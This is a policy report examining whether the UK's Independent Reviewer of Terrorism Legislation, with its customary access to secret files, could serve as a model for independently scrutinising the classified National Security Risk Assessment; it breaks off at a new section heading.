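# The UK's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation as a model for scrutinising secret national risk assessments

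## The Independent Reviewer and the national risk assessment

The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation (the Reviewer) is a person from outside government who examines how the United Kingdom's terrorism laws work in practice. The Reviewer reads secret files and talks to ministers, police and intelligence chiefs, and people whom the police have stopped or detained. The Reviewer then writes reports for ministers, who must by law formally present them to both Houses of Parliament, which normally makes them public.

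The National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) is a classified document in which the government estimates how likely the most serious risks to the country are and how much harm each would do. It covers floods and power cuts as well as extreme risks, such as a severe pandemic, which would do very great harm but are often unlikely in any one year. The Reviewer has no role in the NSRA. But outsiders who want to check it cannot see much of the relevant evidence, and critics of the terrorism laws had the same problem in the 1970s. Ministers responded to those critics by giving one trusted outsider access to the secret files.

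### How the Reviewer's office arose

Bombs in Birmingham pubs killed 21 people on 21 November 1974, and eight days later Parliament passed the first Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act. It outlawed the Irish Republican Army (IRA), let ministers bar people from Great Britain or from Northern Ireland, and gave police wide new powers of arrest and detention. Because the powers were temporary, Parliament had to renew them every six months, and later every year. *Independent Review of Terrorism Laws*, a 2014 lecture by Anderson, the barrister who was then Independent Reviewer, traces independent review to those renewal debates. In March 1977 the Home Secretary, Merlyn Rees, told the Commons that people who did not support the IRA but worried about civil liberties needed to be reassured "in an independent fashion".

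That December the government commissioned Lord Shackleton, a former Labour minister, to assess how the Acts were working. He had to accept that the country still needed such laws, but he could judge how effective they were and how they affected people's liberty. He talked to the police, studied procedures in the Home Office (the interior ministry) and heard from interested groups. His successors have broadly worked the same way. His report of August 1978 found some of the powers "clearly much more valuable than others". Ministers accepted several of his recommendations, including a seven-day limit on detention at ports and the publication of quarterly statistics, which every later reviewer has relied on. They rejected his proposal to let the offence of withholding information about terrorism lapse in Great Britain.

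Shackleton's review was a one-off, as was the next, by the Conservative Earl Jellicoe in 1983. Jellicoe made more than 50 recommendations and complained that the yearly renewal debates were perfunctory. Ministers kept the debates and tried to improve them by giving Parliament an independent review each year. Lord Elton, a Home Office minister, explained the plan to the House of Lords on 8 March 1984. The reviewer would look at the authorities' use of their powers and consider whether Parliament needed to know of any change in how they were used. He or she would see all relevant papers, including sensitive security information and ministers' correspondence. The reviewer would not be a judge. Elton wanted "a person whose reputation would lend authority to his conclusions", because the government would not publish some of the information behind them.

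Anderson treats Elton's words as the founding text of the office, and the arrangement they describe still applies. Readers cannot check the evidence, so they have to rely on the standing of the person who did. Elton was making a statement in a debate, and the reviewer's access to secret papers rests on custom to this day.

Sir Cyril Phillips, Viscount Colville and John Rowe wrote the annual reports between 1984 and 2001, and did not always agree. Colville recommended as early as 1987 that ministers should lose the power to exclude people from parts of the country. Rowe thought the power useful, and still did after an incoming Secretary of State announced that he was inclined to give it up.

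The Terrorism Act 2000 made most of the temporary powers permanent, which ended most of the renewal votes. Some in Parliament thought this made yearly reports more necessary. Lord Carlile, a barrister and former Liberal Democrat MP, agreed to become the first reviewer of the new Act on the morning of 11 September 2001, a few hours before the attacks on New York. He stayed for more than nine years. The timeline on the Independent Reviewer's website dates the office's first statutory basis to 2005, when Parliament required a review of control orders, the restrictions that ministers could place on terrorism suspects without a conviction. By that account, annual review had already run for 21 years on the basis of a minister's promise. Later statutes widened the duty, and Jonathan Hall, who held the post from May 2019 until November 2026, also reviewed the laws against hostile states.

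### What the Reviewer does and does not do

Anderson describes the office as a fusion of three ideas, "unremarkable in themselves, but radical in combination". The government picks someone independent of it, gives that person unrestricted access to classified documents and to the people who work with them, and promptly publishes the conclusions whether it likes them or not. In 2014 he knew of only two governments that invited review on those terms. In his view, the main benefit is that ministers can no longer brush off criticism with the old reply "If you had seen what I have seen", because the Reviewer has seen the same material.

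According to the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, the post is part-time and pays a daily rate, for a three-year term that ministers can renew for another three. The Home Office provides a room for reading and storing secret papers. Hall said he had no staff, though Clive Walker, a retired law professor, served as his special adviser. Hall continued to work from his barristers' chambers in central London. Besides writing annual reports, the Reviewer gives evidence to parliamentary committees and comments in the press.

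The Reviewer's powers are limited. The courts decide cases, and the Reviewer cannot take up a complaint or obtain redress for anyone. A separate Investigatory Powers Commissioner oversees surveillance. Ministers do not have to accept the Reviewer's recommendations, as Shackleton found with the first report. Reviewers have, however, written one-off reports on single events, including the 2017 attack on Westminster Bridge and the police's use of port powers in 2023 to stop Ernest Moret, a French publisher. Such reports can criticise what the police did but cannot overturn it.

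### How the government writes the NSRA

The Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the rest of government, compiles the NSRA from assessments that other departments write. Most of what outsiders know about the method concerns the 2019 edition, because the UK Covid-19 Inquiry obtained evidence on it. *Corporate Witness Statement of Roger Hargreaves* (Hargreaves, 2023), written when he ran the Cabinet Office's crisis unit, describes the process to the inquiry. In 2019 the Cabinet Office merged two separate documents, one on emergencies at home over the next five years and one on wider security risks over the next twenty.

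Departments first propose risks from their own areas. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) released extracts from an internal guide, apparently for the 2019 edition, that set out the conditions for including a risk. The risk had to amount to an emergency under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 or otherwise pose a serious threat to national security, and there had to be a credible possibility of it happening within two years. In general, that meant evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance in the coming year. (The guide also gives this figure as 0.00001 per cent, which is a hundred times too small.) Deliberate attacks could qualify instead through credible evidence that someone had the intent and capability to carry them out and that the UK was vulnerable.

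A steering group of officials from across government then discussed each new candidate risk. It asked, among other things, whether the risk would have consequences that no existing entry covered. Officials could leave a candidate out and mark it for later review if a more likely risk would do much the same damage, and they did the same if they had too little evidence to assess it. The scenarios in the NSRA are therefore meant to represent families of risks rather than list everything that might go wrong, on the theory that a country prepared for the consequences those risks share can cope with many different causes.

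The owner of each risk, usually a department, writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is a severe but plausible version of the event for planners to prepare for. The House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning's *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) calls this a subjective judgement that falls between the worst possible outcome and the most likely one. The owner may consult its chief scientific adviser, the intelligence agencies, industry and outside academics. Cabinet Office officials challenge the draft. In the 2019 method, groups of experts from inside and outside government also reviewed the most cross-cutting risks, with separate groups for subjects such as cyber attacks, natural hazards and human behaviour.

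The owner then fills in a spreadsheet on the harm the scenario would do along seven dimensions: human welfare, behaviour, the economy, essential services, the environment, security and international relations. Most of these break down into indicators, such as deaths in the UK, people needing temporary shelter, or public outrage. Each indicator gets a score from zero to five, and the Cabinet Office combines these scores into an overall impact score. The owner also scores the likelihood and states how confident it is in both judgements. In the 2019 edition, each extra point meant a tenfold increase, so officials treated a risk with a likelihood score of 4 as a hundred times as probable as one with a score of 2.

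The Cabinet Office plots the results on a five-by-five grid of likelihood against impact. A senior official in each owning department clears its entries on behalf of its Secretary of State, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser checks the science, and ministers collectively agree the whole assessment. A second part of the document turns the scenarios into planning assumptions. For each common consequence, officials identify the scenario that produces the most severe version of it, called the driver risk. In 2019 the driver risk for deaths was an influenza-type pandemic, which gave planners a figure of 820,000 excess deaths, up from 750,000 in 2016. Emergency planners across the country work from such figures, so a poor judgement about one scenario can affect plans for quite different emergencies.

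The government has since changed the method, and its *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) sets out the current scales. Likelihood now falls into five bands, divided at 0.2, 1, 5 and 25 per cent. The percentage is the chance of the event happening within five years for accidents and natural hazards, but within two years for malicious acts, because such threats change faster. For example, officials put a pandemic from an as yet unknown pathogen in the 5 to 25 per cent band and give it the highest impact score, based on a scenario in which up to half the population falls ill.

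The Cabinet Office also used to produce a new edition roughly every two years, but the NSRA is now revised more often. In a July 2025 update to the Covid-19 Inquiry, the UK government (2025) described a "dynamic" NSRA, which departments revise in more frequent cycles. One cycle had taken place earlier that year and another began in June. By then, five standing groups of outside and technical experts were meeting to challenge the assessments, with three more to follow by early 2026, and the Cabinet Office had promised a review of the whole method from late 2025. In July 2026 the UK government (2026) was still describing its risk documents as dynamically updated. Unlike an Act of Parliament, which stays the same between amendments, the NSRA could change while it was being reviewed, so a reviewer would have to pick a date and examine the assessment as it stood that day.

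### Classification, vetting and the public version

The British government classifies its papers as Official, Secret or Top Secret. Official-Sensitive is a marking for the more sensitive papers within Official, the lowest level. The Lords committee counted about 130 risks in the 2019 NSRA, under the classifications Official-Sensitive and Secret.

The Official-Sensitive version has a fairly wide readership. Local resilience forums, the partnerships of emergency services, councils and health bodies that plan for emergencies in each area, receive printed copies. The House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning also read it and used it to test its own conclusions. The committee published nothing about the contents and privately suggested changes to two successive ministers. The Covid-19 Inquiry later released pages of the Cabinet Office's *2019 National Security Risk Assessment*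 (2019) with the Official Sensitive marking still on them. A security-cleared reviewer would probably add little at this level that a trusted committee could not. The case for a reviewer is stronger for the Secret material, which the Lords committee did not report seeing.

Someone who wanted to test the evidence behind the NSRA, and not only read the summaries, would most likely need developed vetting. Regular access to Secret papers normally requires a security check, while regular access to Top Secret papers requires developed vetting, which is more intrusive and includes a long personal interview and a look at the candidate's finances. As far as Hargreaves described it, the NSRA itself goes no higher than Secret, but the departments that write it draw on intelligence reports, some of which may well carry a higher classification. The Reviewer's website refers to "a very high degree of clearance"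 without naming the level.

The public gets the National Risk Register, which the government first published in 2008. The 2023 edition drew directly on the NSRA that officials had completed the year before, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023). The current edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July 2026, and the government calls it the external version of the NSRA. It contains 95 risks, of which eight are linked scenarios. The accompanying guide promises an approach that is "transparent by default", but acknowledges that some highly sensitive areas do not appear in the Register or have no entry of their own. Readers cannot tell from the Register how much ministers have held back, and the difference between 95 and 130 does not show it, because the two counts come from editions seven years apart.

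### The open alternative, and the question

Climate policy already has a scrutineer that works in the open, the Climate Change Committee, which Parliament set up as an independent statutory body under the Climate Change Act 2008. It advises the UK government and the devolved administrations on emissions targets, and reports to Parliament on how well the country is adapting to climate change. The committee works from published evidence and publishes its advice, so a sceptical scientist can check the sources and dispute its conclusions. In 2021 its adaptation sub-committee assessed the climate risks to the UK and found that adaptation was falling behind them, although the country had the means to keep up. Ministers can reject the committee's advice, but the Act requires them to lay before Parliament a response to the points in its regular progress reports.

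A body of that kind could probably scrutinise much of the NSRA, but not the Secret parts, because a committee that publishes its evidence cannot use evidence it may not publish. The Reviewer's office exists for that situation, which is the reason to consider copying it. Nobody seems to have published a proposal to do so for the NSRA, so this report uses the term "risk reviewer" for the new office. Copying the statutes alone would not create one. They require the review and the laying of reports, but the Reviewer sees secrets by custom, and the government apparently replies by custom too. The question is whether one person, independent of government and cleared to read the whole NSRA and the evidence behind it, could scrutinise the assessment properly and report on it in public.

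## How much information about extreme risks has to be secret

The argument for a cleared reviewer of the NSRA has four steps:

1. Anyone who scrutinises a risk assessment has to see the evidence behind it.
2. The government cannot safely publish some of that evidence.
3. An open committee therefore cannot do the whole job.
4. A reviewer with security clearance can.

A critic who knows only that officials gave a risk four out of five for likelihood can say that the score looks too high, but cannot find any mistake behind it. A reviewer with security clearance might do better, depending on what officials would show them and what they could then publish. But the first question is how much has to stay secret. If very little does, the government could publish the rest and let an open committee scrutinise it. A risk reviewer might then even do some harm, because ministers could point to the reviewer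 whenever somebody asked them to publish more.

### Reasons for secrecy

Officials have several reasons for keeping parts of a risk assessment secret, and they do not all justify hiding the same things. The most familiar is to protect intelligence sources. If officials raise their estimate of the likelihood of an attack because an informant has told them of a plan, the plotters may infer from the new score alone that somebody has talked. When material comes from an ally, that country normally expects to decide who else sees it, so British ministers might think publication harmless and still not feel free to publish.

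Weak points in infrastructure are sensitive even when the facts come from an engineer's survey. A list of the substations whose loss would black out a region would help a saboteur. Ministers raised this concern in the UK Government's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), their reply to the Lords committee that had examined the NSRA. They refused to make operators of critical infrastructure publish their plans for keeping services running, mainly because departments already worked closely with the operators, but also for security reasons. The same reply mentions that the Environment Agency publishes maps of reservoir flood risk. Those maps might interest a saboteur too, but people who live below a dam need them, so information about weak points is sometimes published despite the risk.

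The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2011 paper *Information Hazards* describes another kind of danger, the risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and either does harm or helps someone to do it. One of Bostrom's examples is the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. He also pointed out that a general idea can be dangerous without the details, and that drawing attention to something already known can be enough. The government may not control such knowledge. Some of it is in scientific journals, where people can still read it even if an official paper is marked Secret.

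Publication can also move markets or offend other governments. If officials named a bank they thought likely to fail, its customers might withdraw their money and cause the failure. The government has found ways round some of these problems. The UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2023) includes an entry headed "Technological failure at a systemically important retail bank", which names no bank, and openly discusses the possible disruption of Russian gas supplies to Europe. Ministers gave only two examples of reasons for leaving information out of that edition, national security and commercial confidentiality.

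The House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning thought that fear of criticism could lead to unnecessary secrecy, although no official list of reasons for secrecy includes political embarrassment. For example, a paper showing that ministers rated a risk highly and then did little about it could embarrass them for years. If officials withhold that paper, outsiders cannot tell whether they did so to protect an informant or to spare ministers criticism.

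### What the Lords committee found

The committee was better placed to judge than most critics because it had read the Official-Sensitive version of the NSRA. It called the secrecy "unwarranted" and wanted much of the information published. It asked the government to adopt a presumption of publication, under which officials would publish everything in that version except where doing so posed a direct risk to national security. Officials could then no longer withhold a passage merely because it might embarrass a minister or annoy a foreign government.

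Two former defence secretaries, Lord Browne and Lord Robertson, sat on the committee, so its members were unlikely to be careless about security. But the committee gave no examples from the document, so readers had to take its judgement on trust. Its finding is good evidence that officials were hiding too much at the Official-Sensitive level, but we can infer little from it about the Secret material.

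The Cabinet Office told the committee privately that nine expert groups scrutinised some of the risks, and the committee complained that details of the groups, including their membership, were hard to find. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry later released an Official-Sensitive paper on the process that names ten groups, including a Human Welfare Group and an Economic Expert Group. Two of the ten are the government and academic halves of an international group, which may explain the different count. Publishing those names seems unlikely to have helped an attacker.

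The committee's witnesses mostly wanted more outside challenge. Its report quotes David Blagden, a lecturer in international security at the University of Exeter, as saying there were "very good reasons for a degree of secrecy around malicious risks", meaning deliberate attacks. He saw much less reason for it with accidents and natural hazards, where the government was only losing the chance to have outsiders test its assumptions. (The report's footnote for the remark points to the evidence of Charlotte Pickles, then director of the think tank Reform, so the words may be hers.)

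This is a sensible first division, but it does not fit every case. An engineer's account of how a power station might fail by accident may also show someone how to make it fail. Planners can also often discuss the consequences of an attack without revealing anything about the attackers. For this reason, the committee asked the government to tell local resilience forums about the consequences of security threats, even where ministers withheld their analysis of the threats. Ministers replied that they already did so.

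The best evidence that secrecy hinders scrutiny came from Ian Lisk, who chaired the Natural Hazards Partnership, a group of public bodies that checks parts of the NSRA. Lisk told the committee that "not all our agencies have the adequate level of clearance" to review the more classified information fully, so the partnership had struggled to examine the whole process. An open committee with no clearance would presumably see even less than these government scientists, whose job included checking the assessment.

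Lisk's evidence alone does not justify creating a risk reviewer, because the government could have vetted more of the partnership's scientists or moved the material on natural hazards into a version they could read. Either would probably have been quicker than setting up a new office.

### The government's reply and what it has published since

In its March 2022 reply, the UK Government agreed with "the principle of sharing as much of the NSRA as possible" but did not promise to publish the Official-Sensitive version. It said that its forthcoming resilience strategy would set out a principle that information on risk should go to everyone who needed it "for awareness or action", in a form that suited each audience. An official applying this principle could start by asking whether the reader needed the information, whereas the committee's rule would require the official to show that publishing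 it was dangerous before withholding it.

Ministers then went further than the reply suggested. They said they had declassified more information than ever before for the 2023 edition of the National Risk Register, which was also the first to follow the structure and content of the NSRA. The UK Government said it had left out highly sensitive information in only "a small number of cases", but readers cannot check this.

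The next edition of the UK Government's *National Risk Register*, published in January 2025, handles sensitive scores in two ways. Officials wrote separate entries for conventional attacks on gas, electricity, fuel and civil nuclear sites, but on the main risk grid they plotted a single score for attacks on infrastructure, averaged across several scenarios. That gives planners a rough idea of the danger without showing which target officials consider the weakest. For malicious drone incidents, officials removed the likelihood and impact chart that had appeared in 2023 and cut the entry from two pages to one. The table of changes records the removal but gives no reason. There may well have been a good one, but anyone can still look up the old rating in the 2023 edition.

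The 2026 register added risks including a cyber attack on water infrastructure and interference in democracy. The government has also started to publish on slower-moving risks, which it took out of the NSRA's main list in 2022. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 medium- and long-term risks under seven themes, including biosecurity and geopolitics, and was the first official assessment of its kind. In June 2026 the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) published its own comparison of health risks over the next five years. The Lords committee's complaint about secrecy is therefore weaker than it was in 2021, though how much weaker depends on the risk, as three examples show.

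### Severe space weather

Eruptions on the Sun can disrupt power grids, satellites and aircraft. Studying them doesn't require secret intelligence, and most of what a scrutineer would want to know about this risk is already public. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, examined this one NSRA entry in detail in *The UK's resilience to severe space weather* (2026).

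The auditors set out the reasonable worst-case scenario for severe space weather, which the Met Office wrote with advice from a group of specialist scientists. It assumes one or two weeks of extreme solar activity, with at least one event about as strong as the storm of September 1859, the largest on record. Air travel could suffer for several weeks, and some areas could lose power for months if transformers failed. In 2025 the government put the chance of severe space weather at 5 to 25 per cent over five years.

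The auditors also explained why the Met Office's estimate of the cost to the UK, about £9 billion, was uncertain. One reason is that current estimates of the economic impact assume satellite navigation fails completely, but in a real storm the signals would come and go, and nobody knows how well each industry would cope with that. The auditors criticised the planning as well. The department coordinating the work had asked others for their response plans in 2023 and 2024 and got few replies, and the government did not know how much it was spending on the risk.

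This is close to what a risk reviewer would do, and the National Audit Office did it in public. The auditors used government documents and interviews as well as published sources, so an outside committee would need the government's cooperation, but it would not need to keep its findings secret.

The auditors did not directly cover local emergency responses or the devolved nations, but an open body could examine those too. They also left out the armed forces' procedures for space weather, which would be harder to examine in public. These procedures matter. In May 1967 a solar storm blacked out American polar surveillance radars, and US nuclear bomber squadrons mobilised for a strike on the Soviet Union before anyone identified the Sun as the cause. It is reasonable to keep secret how well British forces would handle a similar failure, so a reviewer would need clearance to check it.

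### An engineered pathogen

An engineered pathogen is a germ that someone has altered, perhaps so that it spreads more easily or does more harm. According to the news site The Record, an earlier edition of the government's public risk register put the chance of a larger-scale chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack at 1 to 5 per cent and classed it as catastrophic. Because that figure covers all four kinds of weapon, readers cannot tell how much of it comes from biological weapons, let alone engineered pathogens.

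They also cannot check how officials arrived at it. For accidents and natural hazards, departments estimate likelihood from data, modelling and expert analysis. For attacks, they combine the attackers' intent, their capability and the target's vulnerability into one percentage. If the attack involved an engineered pathogen, the evidence on intent would come largely from intelligence. The evidence on capability would be partly scientific, and a careful account of what a small group could now make in a laboratory would be an information hazard in Bostrom's sense. An account of vulnerability would show which defences were likely to fail. An open committee could not publish any of this in useful detail.

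The impact is easier to examine. Hospitals, vaccine factories and protective equipment matter in any serious epidemic, and the government already publishes a pandemic scenario that outsiders can criticise. When UKHSA announced its assessment of health risks, it put respiratory infections with pandemic potential at the top. An open committee could find many gaps in the country's defences by studying natural outbreaks, though not those only a deliberately altered germ would expose.

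An information hazard remains even when readers have security clearance, because each new reader of a dangerous method slightly raises the chance that it leaks. A sensible reviewer would therefore ask for the method only if necessary. The reviewer could instead ask which specialists had examined it, whether they disagreed and how officials turned their views into a score.

### A nuclear attack

Of the three examples, the government publishes least about a nuclear attack on the UK by another state. The contents pages of the 2025 register list a conventional attack on the UK mainland and a nuclear miscalculation between other countries, and put chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks under terrorism, but have no separate entry for a state's nuclear attack on the UK. In its guide's passage on conflict between states, the government acknowledges that the 2026 edition omits some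 highly sensitive areas. A nuclear attack is an obvious candidate, but the government has not said that it is one of them.

Several of the reasons for secrecy apply here. An estimate of the likelihood of an attack would probably draw on intelligence about foreign forces, some of it from allies, and another government might read a change in the estimate as a signal. Plans for keeping the state running after an attack would obviously interest an enemy.

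For decades, scientists have published research on the blast, fire and fallout from nuclear weapons. An open committee could use it to estimate deaths, hospital losses and food shortages, and then ask what the country had prepared.

The secret files may contain less evidence about the likelihood of nuclear war than people expect. There has never been a nuclear war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so even a reader with full access might find only some useful reports on foreign forces and a good deal of judgement. The public cannot currently tell whether officials have strong evidence for their view or are mostly guessing. A reviewer with security clearance could usefully tell them which, without revealing any of the reports.

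### What needs disclosure and what needs clearance

About a third of the entries in the 2025 register's contents list come under terrorism, cyber attacks, state threats or conflict. The rest are mostly accidents, severe weather, disease and failures of supply, and the main obstacle to scrutinising these is that the government has not published enough. Officials used 25,000 pieces of data in the full assessment they finished in 2022, but the register typically gives each risk a page or two. An open committee could do most of the scrutiny if the government released the data and assumptions behind the scores and named the experts who had checked them. Officials would first have to remove some details, such as the location of a critical transformer. The committee could scrutinise much of the work on the consequences of attacks in the same way.

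A smaller set of material does need a reader with security clearance. It includes the evidence on attackers' intentions and abilities, the weaknesses of particular sites, and anything the public register leaves out entirely. These are probably a minority of the NSRA's entries, but they include some of the extreme risks, where a mistake could lead to the most deaths.

Some outsiders already see classified material. In the foreword to the UK Government's 2025 risk register, the responsible minister, Pat McFadden, said he had brought in external experts to examine the classified assessments. By July 2026 each panel reviewing them had an independent chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). The Cabinet Office did not mention any public report by the panels. Parliament still has no one who has seen the secret evidence and can tell MPs and peers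 in public whether it is any good.

Such a reviewer could also check whether officials were keeping the right information secret, which nobody can do from outside. It would make sense for the government to publish what it safely can before the reviewer starts. Otherwise the reviewer could spend much of a part-time job on papers about floods and solar storms that competent outside scientists could have checked.

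## Access to secret material by law or by custom

Discussions of the Reviewer's "access" tend to conflate three things. Clearance is the state's permission to see material up to a certain level of secrecy. Access, in the narrower sense, means that officials actually show a person the papers. Power means that the person can force officials to produce papers they would rather keep. The Reviewer has clearance and, by custom, gets access, but has no power to compel anyone to produce papers.

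The reviewer needs developed vetting clearance. The Home Office's *Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation* (2026), the advertisement for Hall's successor, warned candidates that the checks could take months. It also told them to expect to visit the Home Office building in London at least monthly, because they could read the more highly classified papers only in a secure place.

Clearance also limits who can help a reviewer. In 2016 ministers gave Anderson three months to examine the intelligence agencies' powers to collect data in bulk. *Shades of Independent Review*, his later account of his time in office, recalls that he could choose only people who already held developed vetting clearance. A risk reviewer would probably want help from virologists and nuclear engineers, many of whom will never have needed this clearance, so the vetting would have to start well before the work did.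 Clearance alone would not give them access to secret files, since even officials with developed vetting are not entitled to read whatever they like.

### What the statutes require

The Reviewer's main legal basis is section 36 of the Terrorism Act 2006, which does not mention secret papers. It requires the Home Secretary to appoint a person to review how the main terrorism laws operate. That person must report on the Terrorism Act 2000 at least once every twelve months, and must make sure that somebody reviews any case in which the police hold a suspect for more than 14 days under an extended warrant. The Home Secretary must lay the reports before Parliament and may pay the reviewer. The section does not require the reviewer to be a lawyer, to have security clearance or to be independent.

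Parliament has extended these duties several times but has never given the Reviewer a right to see any material. Section 44 of the Counter-Terrorism and Security Act 2015 added several more laws to the Reviewer's remit, including a power to seize the passports of people the police suspect of travelling abroad for terrorism. Section 45 loosened the timetable, so the Reviewer now has to cover only the Terrorism Act 2000 every year, and tells ministers each January which other reviews to expect.

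The same gap appears in section 63 of the National Security Act 2023, which created a separate reviewer for the laws against hostile states. The section sets out in some detail what a minister may cut from a report before publication, but it gives the reviewer no right to see the evidence. Section 64 requires the reviewer to consider every year whether the police followed the rules when they detained certain suspects. This can't be done without custody records, and the section gives no right to those either. A court might infer some duty to cooperate from the duty to hold a review, but a reviewer would have to take the government to court to find out.

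### The Australian Monitor's powers

Australian law defines its reviewer's role in much more detail. Anderson called the British provisions "scattered and uninformative" compared with Australia's Independent National Security Legislation Monitor Act 2010, whose 34 sections set out the Monitor's functions, powers, duties and immunities. The Monitor can summon people to hearings and require them to produce documents. Anyone who fails to attend or withholds a document can go to prison for up to six months.

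James Renwick, a barrister who was Monitor from 2017 to 2020, has described how he worked. He would announce an inquiry, invite submissions and question the agencies in a confidential session. He also held public hearings, at which he gave his tentative view of a law and let people respond. The Reviewer holds no formal hearings and relies on private meetings.

The Australian office was insecure despite its detailed statute. Blackbourn (2017), in *The UK's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism*, described its "difficult existence" since the first Monitor took up the post in April 2011. Parliament had passed the Act a year earlier, and until the Monitor started, nobody could use the power to summon witnesses.

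### How Anderson got the files in 2012

The best-documented case of a Reviewer getting papers without a power to demand them concerned a bill outside the Reviewer's remit. In October 2011 the government proposed to let judges in civil cases use a closed material procedure, in which the judge takes account of secret evidence that one side and its lawyers never see. A security-cleared barrister, called a special advocate, sees it on that side's behalf, but cannot take instructions from the client once the closed part of the case begins. People suing the government over their treatment might therefore lose without learning why.

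In January 2012 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, asked Anderson for his opinion. Two of the government's claims rested on information that the committee could not see. Ministers said that courts could not resolve some civil cases fairly without the new procedure, and that the United States was worried about sharing intelligence with a country whose courts might disclose it.

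Anderson started with the first claim and asked officials for briefings. The briefings did not answer all his questions, and he told the committee that he could not reach a definite view. He added that he did not know whether the security establishment was being too cautious or the government lacked the evidence for its case.

Anderson said the remarks "appear to have galvanised the Government". Officials gave him unrestricted access to seven cases. He read all the secret material in them and discussed it with the departments and agencies involved and the independent barristers representing them. He cautiously concluded that there was a "small but indeterminate category" of national security claims for which it was better to have the procedure available, despite its faults.

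This helped the government, but Anderson thought ministers were asking for too much. He argued that the judge should decide whether a case needed the procedure, and that the government's opponents should be able to request it too. Amendments to that effect became law in the Justice and Security Act 2013, after the government lost some votes and made concessions. During the debates on the bill, 14 MPs and 17 peers referred to his evidence 87 times in all. About half of those references concerned his conclusions on classified matters, which no one else in the debate could have provided independently of the government.

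This account comes mainly from Anderson, who had some reason to favour it, but the committee's reports and the parliamentary record support much of it. It shows that a reviewer with no powers can get secret files by saying publicly that officials have not shown enough, which reveals no secrets. A risk reviewer could likewise report, for instance, that officials had not produced enough evidence to judge their score for a biological attack.

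But Anderson had an advantage that a risk reviewer would usually lack. The government wanted Parliament to pass a controversial bill, and "I have not seen the evidence" was about the most damaging thing he could say. Parliament does not vote on the NSRA. Ministers who read that a reviewer could not assess one of their scores might be briefly embarrassed and then do nothing.

Anderson also knew that something was missing, because the government had claimed that certain cases existed, so he could ask to see them. If officials had given him a large file and left out one awkward paper without telling him, he might never have complained.

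### Anderson's request for a right of access

In February 2014, Anderson thought that a full statutory basis for the office would be logical but was "perhaps not pressing". Reviewers had in practice received what they needed, and both sides knew that a reviewer who was denied it could go to Parliament or the press. But in his annual report that July, he recommended that the government consider writing access to classified information into law, along with powers to gather information. He later said that the Australian Act had inspired the recommendation.

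Ministers agreed to give Anderson a more flexible timetable and a wider remit, though not as wide as he wanted. They rejected his request for a statutory right of access to information. In a letter included in the Home Office's *The Government Response to the Annual Report* (2015), the Home Secretary said that such a right was unnecessary because "such information has always been provided to the Independent Reviewer, when requested". She invited Anderson to tell her of any occasion when it had not been.

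The word "always" is an overstatement, given the briefings of 2012, though the Home Secretary could have replied that the bill lay outside Anderson's statutory duties and that he got the files in the end. Her offer was also a little odd, since the Reviewer would have to take complaints about withheld papers to the minister whose department might be withholding them. If officials did hand over everything, it is hard to see what ministers would have lost by making this a legal duty, though Hall later argued that the Reviewer might have lost something.

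### Hall and Renwick on powers

Hall and Renwick's *Is it Better to Review or Monitor Terror Laws?* contains their speeches from a debate on the question in November 2022 at the Inner Temple, a London barristers' society. Hall admitted at the start that relying on convention "is rarely enough", and gave his opponent an example, Boris Johnson's unlawful suspension of Parliament. He also admitted that he could not compel the government or the police to show him something if they refused. He would have to ask them "Has it come to this?" and invite them to imagine how Parliament and the media would react. He had not had any problems so far.

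After the debate Hall set out his case more fully in the barristers' magazine Counsel. He thought it better for ministers to fear a public row than a legal demand. Parliament has to define any power it grants, and he believed this tempts governments to write a narrow remit at the same time. He also suspected that written powers would "risk ossifying the exchange of information", because officials could decline to hand over anything they had not been formally required to provide. As evidence, he pointed out that Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee had statutory powers and still complained of poor cooperation from the agencies.

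The argument about remits has some support. The Australian Monitor does not comment on bills because the Act does not cover them, and Renwick was glad to be spared the work, since Australia passes more than 150 laws a year. Hall, by contrast, published notes on terrorism bills, which MPs and peers often cited. Officials have also shown the Reviewer things well outside the statutory remit. In 2015 the Home Office let Anderson read a draft bill on extremism, in his words "no doubt hoping for my public approval". He did not give it, and later said that no other document had alarmed him as much during his six years in the post.

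Other parts of Anderson's experience count against Hall's argument. Ministers set narrow terms of reference, without consulting him, for his non-statutory review of deporting people to countries that had promised not to mistreat them. His broadest assignment came from a 2014 Act of Parliament, which required a review of the whole law on investigatory powers such as phone interception. He had also wanted the Reviewer's permanent remit to include any law so far as it related to counter-terrorism or national security, wording he took from the Australian Act. British ministers refused, partly because they feared "an unhelpful precedent". Ministers who want a narrow review seem able to get one with or without a statute.

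Hall's suspicion about ossified exchanges is harder to assess, because he gave no example of a reviewer whose informal access shrank after Parliament granted formal powers. The Intelligence and Security Committee's complaint shows that powers do not guarantee cooperation, but not that the committee would have done better without them.

Renwick did have one small example. The head of an agency once hinted that he might not hand over material to which Renwick was entitled. Renwick asked whether he wanted "the comfort of a subpoena", meaning a formal order to produce it, and the man replied that his agency always complied with the law. It was the only such problem Renwick had as Monitor. An official in that position may welcome an order, because nobody can then blame him for giving secrets away. This suggests that a power to compel disclosure can be held in reserve without spoiling the informal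 exchanges that Hall values.

More generally, Renwick said that conventions "sometimes do break down when you most need them". Ireland was then planning a similar office, and he had told the Irish authorities that it needed statutory powers. He believed that the draft law would let the intelligence agencies refuse to give material to the new examiner, which he called a fundamental flaw.

Neither man reported a lasting refusal, so we cannot tell from their experience which system would cope better with a minister determined to withhold material. The two systems probably work in much the same way in an ordinary year, but the Australian Monitor has a legal right to rely on if a minister refuses access.

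### A new office with no history

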